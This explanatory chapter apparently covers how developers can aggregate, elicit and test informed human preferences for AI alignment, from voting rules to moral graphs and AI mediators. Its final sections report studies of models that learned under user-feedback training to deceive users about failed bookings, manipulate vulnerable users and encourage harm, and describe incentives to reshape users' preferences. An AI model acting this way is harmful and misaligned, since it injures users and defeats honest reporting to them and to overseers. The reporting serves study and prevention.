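Ask wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. More information wouldn't settle which rule to use, because nobody has made a mistake. A supporter of majority comparison can say that most of the group prefers Tell to Ask, and that it shouldn't matter whether Wait is on the list. Without Wait, Tell would also win the Borda count, by 3 points to 2. A supporter of the Borda count can reply that two people consider Tell the worst policy, while everyone ranks Ask first or second.

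Each rule also has a technical weakness. Under the Borda count, the three supporters of Tell could pretend to prefer Wait to Ask. Tell would then win with 6 points, against 5 for Wait and 4 for Ask. This incentive to lie is a serious drawback for a developer trying to learn people's informed preferences.

Comparing policies in pairs by majority vote can fail to produce a winner. If one person ranks Tell over Ask over Wait, a second ranks Ask over Wait over Tell, and a third ranks Wait over Tell over Ask, then a majority prefers Tell to Ask, Ask to Wait, and Wait to Tell. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent.

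The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and giving no single person control of the result. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter that relates these results to RLHF, also covers special cases where they don't apply. In one such case, the options lie along a scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

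The five people's preferences fit this pattern, since the policies run from most to least forthcoming. With an odd number of such voters, majority comparison always produces a winner, and nobody can gain by reporting false preferences that also fit the pattern. That is a good reason to use majority comparison here, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Training an ordinary preference model on their comparisons would in effect apply the Borda count instead.

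### Three ways to choose fair principles

Gabriel expects reasonable people to keep disagreeing about morality, and so looks for fair ways to choose principles for AI systems without imposing one group's moral views on everyone else.

One way is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which some people support because they consider life sacred and others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. Nobody has to adopt anyone else's outlook, but the shared principles offer limited guidance. Rights against violence have wide support but rule out few actions. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including transparency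 and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. The five people could agree that the assistant must never lie about hearing loss and still be split between Tell and Ask.

Another way is to ask what people would choose from behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. They would not know their moral beliefs or their position in society, so they couldn't favour themselves. But someone would still have to decide how cautious the people behind the veil would be. Suppose 60 in 100 patients want the facts immediately and 40 don't. Tell is worth 10 to each of the 60 and 2 to each of the 40, for an average of 6.8. Ask is worth 6 to everyone, because the question is a little worrying.

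Behind a veil of ignorance, a chooser who goes by the average picks Tell, and one who protects whoever does worst picks Ask. John Harsanyi used a veil to argue for the average, whereas Gabriel suggests that people behind it might favour the worst off. The veil removes self-interest, but it is another idealisation procedure, and whoever specifies it has to make further choices.

The remaining approach is to combine people's actual views. Gabriel sees formidable obstacles to having a system continuously add up everybody's preferences, partly because of results such as Arrow's impossibility theorem. In a more democratic version, people discuss and vote on the principles the system should follow. This can give the result a legitimacy that hypothetical agreement lacks, because people have actually endorsed it. But someone has to decide who votes and by which rule, and voters can be uninformed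 or share the moral errors of their time.

Gabriel suggests combining these approaches. For the medical assistant, an overlapping consensus could set the limits, such as a ban on lying, and people could vote on the policies that remain. The veil of ignorance could then help check whether the majority had ignored how its choice affects everyone else. This combination would still favour some standpoints over others, but people on the losing side could see where it did so and argue for a change.

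### Asking which values are wiser

A vote records which policy people want but not why. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a method that records more of people's reasons in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define values by what people pay attention to when they choose, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, when someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, checking that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects a value, but checking that it is open does not.

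Their method produces a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations.

1. A chatbot asks each person what an AI assistant should consider when answering a difficult question. If the person replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves or about someone they admire.
2. A language model summarises the answers on a card, which the person can correct.
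3. The model merges duplicate cards and writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular situation.
4. Other participants judge whether the person in the story became wiser. A wiser value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters.
5. If most of them say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.
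6. PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages, scores the values. An arrow from a high-scoring value is worth more than an arrow from a low-scoring one.

Suppose 10 people judge honesty wiser than reassurance, and 8 judge that helping patients decide how much to hear is wiser than honesty. Counting votes puts honesty first. But suppose each value starts with 1 point and adds 85% of its total to the score of the value judged wiser than it. Reassurance then has 1 point, honesty 1.85 and helping patients decide about 2.57, so helping patients decide comes first. This scoring lets people build on one another's judgements, but people who only compared honesty with reassurance also add to the score of a value they never considered.

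Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and politics. Each person chose one of three questions, about abortion, a child who refuses to do homework, or the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. Half finished within 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows between them and only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented. After seeing one value that others had judged wiser than their own and one judged less wise, a similar share thought their own value's position in the graph was fair.

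The result most relevant to informed preferences concerns "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often in conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added more people's judgements, it rose in the PageRank scores but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The method may therefore give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though the evidence covers only one value on one question.

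The third step is the weakest. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so people may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A developer could test for it by showing half the participants a story in which the change goes the other way. If both groups approve of the change they are shown, their approval is weak evidence of which value is wiser.

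The method also makes no recommendation when people can't agree on a wiser value, which happened about 4% of the time. If both sides in the group of five came to see helping patients decide as wiser, that would favour Ask. If the three still insisted on Tell, the group would need a vote.

### Group statements written by an AI mediator

Another approach is to look for a position that people on both sides can accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to write such positions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains how it works with groups of up to five people.

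1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A personalised preference model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
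6. The system writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members vote again.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The advantage is modest, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators took minutes. Discussions with the AI mediator also reduced disagreement within groups, while unmediated discussions did not. The AI's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the size of each group, but its revised statements gave minority opinions extra weight.

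The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to its success. They used the Schulze method, which picks the option that beats every other in majority comparisons, if one exists. With drafts for Tell, Ask and Wait, and correct predictions of the five people's rankings, it would pick Tell, whereas a Borda count would pick Ask. Better drafting may produce a fourth policy that everyone likes more, but otherwise the developer's choice of voting rule still decides the result.

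By design, the Habermas Machine also combines opinions without checking how well informed they are. If four of the five members wrongly think that only people with kidney disease lose their hearing, the most popular statement could repeat that error. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests giving people trustworthy information before or during the discussion, as deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies do. In the treatment case, the members would read the fact sheet before writing their opinions.

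The article also proposes a way to include far more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of 10. The system would combine the opinions at each table into a statement, then combine the statements from each group of 10 tables, then combine the resulting 10 statements into one. Residents could inspect the statements at each level. But if each level followed its majority, a view could win with the support of 216 of the 1,000 residents (6 people at each of 6 tables in each of 6 groups). Assigning people to tables at random makes this very unlikely, and a final vote by all 1,000 would catch it.

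### Public input into written principles

Developers can also ask the public to help write the principles that an AI judge applies. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic, people submitted statements on the website Pol.is and voted on one another's, and those with broad support became the principles. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the resulting principles as vague. These included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", which nearly anyone could support. When the researchers ran two similar exercises for comparison, participants rated the moral graph higher on every question about legitimacy, though the researchers were testing their own method.

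Vague principles leave the difficult decisions to the AI judge. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to be helpful could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. Asking the public to vote on cases like this, as well as on general principles, would show whether people who support the same principle want the same behaviour.

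Public input has had limited reach. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found only one attempt to make Constitutional AI more participatory, which included only US citizens. OpenAI has funded research on public input, including the work on the moral graph, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme.

### Preferences as evidence of something else

Anyone using these methods still has to decide what to combine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target because people construct them from their values, norms and reasons. In their view, preferences are useful evidence about what matters to people, but not the goal itself.

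Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy an AI system that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that would not show that they consider it acceptable overall. If the developer wants to know what is acceptable, giving copyright holders a veto may be better than counting every answer equally. Similarly, a majority of raters who don't notice a form of discrimination can outvote the people it harms. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm.

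The standards they want people to negotiate instead would differ by role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. When someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. That standard favours Ask over Tell, whereas the standards of a good medical adviser might favour Tell. Negotiating standards should also be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, because people only need to settle the rules for a particular role.

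Edelman and colleagues, including Gabriel and the creators of the moral graph, extend this argument to institutions. A person may want meaningful connection, but a social media platform measures engagement, the company that runs it counts daily users, and investors look at revenue. So an assistant can do what the company wants and still fail its users.

Their remedy is "thick models of value", which represent what people care about together with their reasons and the social practices involved. Such a model should distinguish a lasting value from an addiction or a passing fad. They object that preference theories can't do this without borrowing standards from elsewhere. For example, they ask what counts as "full information". The criticism is fair, but their alternative needs similar choices, because someone has to decide what counts as a value or as a gain in wisdom. They describe their approach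 as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

A defender of informed preferences can reply that negotiation needs an account of informed agreement too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to conceding this. They suggest that the copyright veto could be justified on the grounds that everyone would prefer it on reflection, once they properly understood its costs and benefits. They would also let AI systems follow the norms that people would hypothetically agree to when those people can't reach an actual agreement. Both suggestions rely on what people would want under better conditions, so they raise the familiar questions about which facts people should have and how they should reason.

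This reply doesn't show that preferences are the right target. People can have good reason to keep an agreement even when they would prefer to break it, and a copyright holder's claim may not depend on how many users share it. Negotiating standards also reduces how much people need to learn, since they can learn about a few rules instead of every question a patient might ask.

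## Checking that the learned preferences are informed and not manufactured

Voting and negotiation both carry over participants' mistakes, so a developer should check for two failures before relying on people's judgements. People's preferences may still be uninformed, because the briefing left out an important fact or they misunderstood it. Their preferences may also be manufactured, that is, produced by the briefing, the form of the question or the AI system itself.

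A preference can pass one of these checks and fail the other. A woman who has never heard of the hearing loss may choose answer A every time anyone asks her. Her preference is stable but uninformed, so she needs more information. A man who has spent a week talking to a persuasive assistant may know every figure on the fact sheet and still hold a view that the assistant gave him, so he may need some time away from the assistant.

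### Six tests

| Test | What the developer does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed control group | Asks some raters twice without briefing them | Changes that would have happened anyway | Whether facts or slant caused the other changes |
| Retest after a delay | Asks the same raters again weeks later | Moods, guesses and effects that fade | Ignorance that lasts |
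| Reversed order | Gives half the raters the same facts in the opposite order | Preferences that depend on what came first | Facts missing from both versions |
| Strongest opposing case | Shows raters the best argument against the briefing | Effects of hearing only one side | Errors that both sides share |
| Different ways of asking | Has raters choose, score and set limits | Preferences that the form of the question created | Errors that affect every answer |
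| Comparison with experts | Compares assisted non-experts with specialists | Facts that the raters still lack | Whose priorities should count |

The developer should assign raters to the control group at random and give them a text on another subject that is as long as the briefing. Otherwise, the briefed raters might change their answers only because they had spent longer on the task. The articles on pasta and chess served this purpose in the study of simulated voters.

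### How often people change their answers anyway

People often change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each participant completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and every session included the same six pairs of patients. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs and at most 1% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed.

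On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain these changes. They were also less consistent when their other choices suggested they gave the two patients similar priority.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study and analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, these people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, doing so more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

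These percentages understate how often two answers will differ. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). At 6%, the figure is about 11%. A developer who asks once before a briefing and once after it should therefore expect many changes even if the briefing has no effect. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier research that measured such reversals directly and found that 8% to 20% of people changed their verdict on whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

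Judgements that describe something may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of AI answers on form, on meaning and overall, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Ratings and choices aren't directly comparable, but this is a reason to measure consistency separately for each kind of question.

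A retest can show that an answer has changed, but not why. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer of the patients' features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired. Other people seemed to vary at random. In the treatment case, a rater might also forget that the hearing loss is permanent, so staff should repeat the factual quiz at the retest. If she still passes but gives a different answer, she may have reconsidered.

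To see what kind of content people score inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. A developer could drop the non-attitudes, but the constructed preferences require a better question.

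Ghafouri and colleagues also point out a problem that no consistency test can detect. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may pass every retest, even if the developer meant "reassuring". Staff could find this out by asking some raters what they thought the question meant.

### How much of a change to credit to information

To test for order effects, the developer could have half the raters read about the benefits first and the other half about the hearing loss first. If about 80 in 100 choose answer B in both groups, the order made little difference. But if 90 in 100 choose it in one group and 60 in the other, the average of 75 describes neither group. Both kidney studies shuffled the order between presentations, so their figures combine order effects with changes over time. To separate the two, a developer also needs a group that sees the same order twice.

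The developer then presents the opposing case to test whether the briefing changed raters' judgements only because they had heard one side. Suppose 100 raters each make one judgement, and 30 of them change it after a briefing. A control group of 100 similar raters gets no briefing, and 10 of them change their judgements. The developer can therefore attribute about 20 of those 30 changes to the briefing. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 11 changes either way.

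The briefed raters then read the strongest opposing case, and 12 of the 30 change back. The developer can't credit all 18 remaining changes to the briefing, because some may be among the 10 that would have happened anyway. It also shouldn't subtract all 10 from the 18, because some of those 10 may be among the 12 changes that were reversed.

| Ordinary changes among the 12 reversed | Ordinary changes among the 18 that lasted | Lasting changes credited to the briefing |
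|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 |

The briefing therefore produced between 8 and 18 lasting changes. To narrow this range, the developer can ask the control group a third time, after another unrelated text. If 4 of its 10 changes reverse, the best estimate is the middle row. Of the original 30 changes, the briefing caused about 12 that lasted after the opposing case and 8 that did not, and the other 10 would have happened anyway.

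The developer has the best grounds for crediting the 12 changes to information. But the control group shows only that the briefing caused them, and the raters may have been swayed by its wording rather than its facts. The 8 were not necessarily mistakes either, since the opposing case may have been more persuasive without being better informed. The developer should ask these raters which fact or argument changed their minds, and should also count anyone who first changed their mind after reading the opposing case.

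The result also depends heavily on the control group. If the question were as hard as the hardest kidney pairs, around 30 in 100 people might change their answers without any briefing, and the developer could not attribute any of the 30 changes to information.

### Asking in different ways and asking experts

To check whether the form of a question created a preference, staff can work out what an answer implies and ask about that directly. After reading the fact sheet, Ruth rated hearing loss as 6 times as bad as relief is good. Since 20 extra patients in 100 get relief, her rating implies that she should accept any risk of hearing loss below about 3.3 in 100 (20 divided by 6).

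Staff could then ask Ruth for the highest risk she would accept. If she says 3 in 100, her answers roughly agree. If she says 1 in 100, this implies a figure of 20, and by that answer she would refuse the treatment that her first answer favours. Averaging 6 and 20 would give a number that she never endorsed. Staff should instead show her the conflict and, if she can't resolve it, record her as undecided.

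None of these questions would reveal a fact that Ruth has never heard, but a comparison with experts might. Suppose doctors answer 90 of 100 factual questions about the treatment correctly. Non-experts get 50 right on their own and 80 right with help from a briefing or an AI assistant. The help has closed 30 points of a 40-point gap. The developer can use the questions that non-experts still get wrong to decide what to add or explain better.

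Experts are a less reliable standard for the preference itself. Suppose 80% of briefed non-experts want answer B, but 95% of doctors do. The doctors may know something that the fact sheet leaves out, or they may care more about warning patients than patients do. The developer can ask the doctors for their reasons, add any missing facts to the sheet and brief a new group of non-experts. If support for B rises to 92%, missing facts explained most of the gap, but if it stays at 80%, the doctors probably have different priorities.

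### When an assistant shapes the preferences that judge it

An assistant may talk to the same person for years, and over that time it can help shape the preferences by which the person judges it. Kanwal and Tran write their condition of reflective endorsement, which relies on the person's later preferences, as:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ (tau) is everything that happens, including what the assistant does and how the person's beliefs and preferences develop. The person's preferences at the end are θ_T (theta). D measures how dissatisfied someone with those preferences would be with what happened, and D is high if they would prefer an alternative that was readily available. The limit on D is ε (epsilon).

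An assistant can reduce D by bringing about a better outcome, or by changing θ_T so that the person no longer minds a bad one. Suppose the limit on D is 2, and Ruth loses her hearing after the treatment. If the assistant informed her honestly and let her decide, she may later wish she had waited, making D 3. If it spent months persuading her that only weak people have regrets, D may be 0. She loses her hearing in both cases, but only the manipulative assistant meets the condition.

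Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions. One compares how the person's preferences develop with the assistant to how they would develop under some baseline, and limits both the total difference and the difference at any one time. Suppose Ruth's figure would be 8 after talking to a nurse, but is 1 after talking to the assistant. The difference of 7 would exceed a limit of 3. But an assistant that used the same methods and left her figure at 5 would stay within the limit.

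The baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, but leave the choice of baseline and limits to others. They also acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction.

Another condition requires that factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences do not grow on average. This would rule out telling Ruth that hearing loss is rarer than it is. But if she already believes that the treatment is harmless, an assistant that never corrects her satisfies this condition, because her error hasn't grown. The assistant hasn't changed her preferences either, and if she is among the 98 in 100 who keep their hearing, she will probably be satisfied at the end. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may help reduce errors where the evidence is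 reliable, but the formal condition doesn't require this. An assistant can therefore meet all three conditions without correcting her false belief.

### Earlier preferences, later ones or both

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to judge a system's behaviour when the person's preferences can change. The table applies three of them to Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would if he came to believe in them.

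| Whose preferences count | If Bob starts as a non-believer | If Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Never shows him conspiracy theories | Always shows them |
| Bob's at the end | Shows them from the start | Always shows them |
| Both, each with a veto | Does nothing | Does nothing |

A system that serves a person's earlier preferences can hold them to things they no longer want, even though those preferences may seem safest because the system can't influence the past. If Bob starts as a believer and later loses interest, the system will try to convert him back. It will also keep the aspiring poet writing long after he has come to hate it.

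Relying on later preferences gives the system what Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche for influence incentives", because the person's earlier objections are ignored. They consider standard RLHF close to this approach. Raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Giving both sets of preferences a veto avoids these problems, but often leaves the system unable to act. Adding their ratings together is no safer. Bob's old and new preferences rate exposure to conspiracy theories at minus 100 and plus 100, which cancel out. But if the system could make him fanatical enough to rate it at plus 150, the total would favour exposing him. The system would then have an incentive to intensify his new preferences as well as to create them.

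Carroll and colleagues also consider systems that plan only for the near future. Such a system can't carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it may still choose a misleading headline that gets an immediate click, even if the reader later loses trust as a result. A system that plans further ahead would take the lost trust into account but could also find slower ways to influence people, so no planning horizon is safe in every case.

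Another approach treats one set of preferences, such as a person's informed preferences, as correct. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this category. A system that satisfies the chosen preferences may still change what the person wants.

Developers could also use the preferences that the person would have developed without the system. They could estimate these by randomly assigning some people to a control group that goes without the assistant for several months. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar experiment, run before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

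The drawback is that an assistant could no longer get credit for improving anyone's preferences. People without the assistant may never learn about the hearing loss, so their preferences aren't necessarily better. The control group shows how much the assistant has changed people, but the developer still has to find out whether it changed them by informing them. As with the novel that turns its readers into egoists, that can require judging the content.

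### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a system learns from the approval of people it can influence. They trained a small language model on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models. As a therapist, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when this pleased the user. As a booking assistant, it learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error.

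The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to prevent this were only partly successful. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the therapist's safety test scores but had little effect on its harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

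These experiments are two years old and used small models and no real users. They show how manipulation can arise but don't measure how common it is. They also reveal a weakness in tests that report averages. If an assistant reversed the views of 2 in 100 people, average support for an answer would move by at most 2 percentage points. A random sample of 50 users would have a 36% chance of including none of these people (0.98^50). Developers should look at the individuals whose views change most, and recruit people who may be easy to influence.

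More recently, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude to find those that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and were more common on topics such as relationships. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

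In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more harmful response higher. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

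This is good evidence that real users' approval can reward the wrong kind of influence, as in the 2024 simulations. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because conversations rarely show what happened afterwards. They also acknowledge that some people may have a lasting wish to let an assistant decide for them. To distinguish this from a passing preference, a developer could ask the same users again a month later, after a period without the assistant.

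*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation more directly, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It separately records how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, with real stakes for some decisions. Both measurements would be useful in Ruth's case. If her figure rises from 6 to 15 during a conversation, the developer has to read what the assistant said to tell whether it explained what deafness is like or frightened her.
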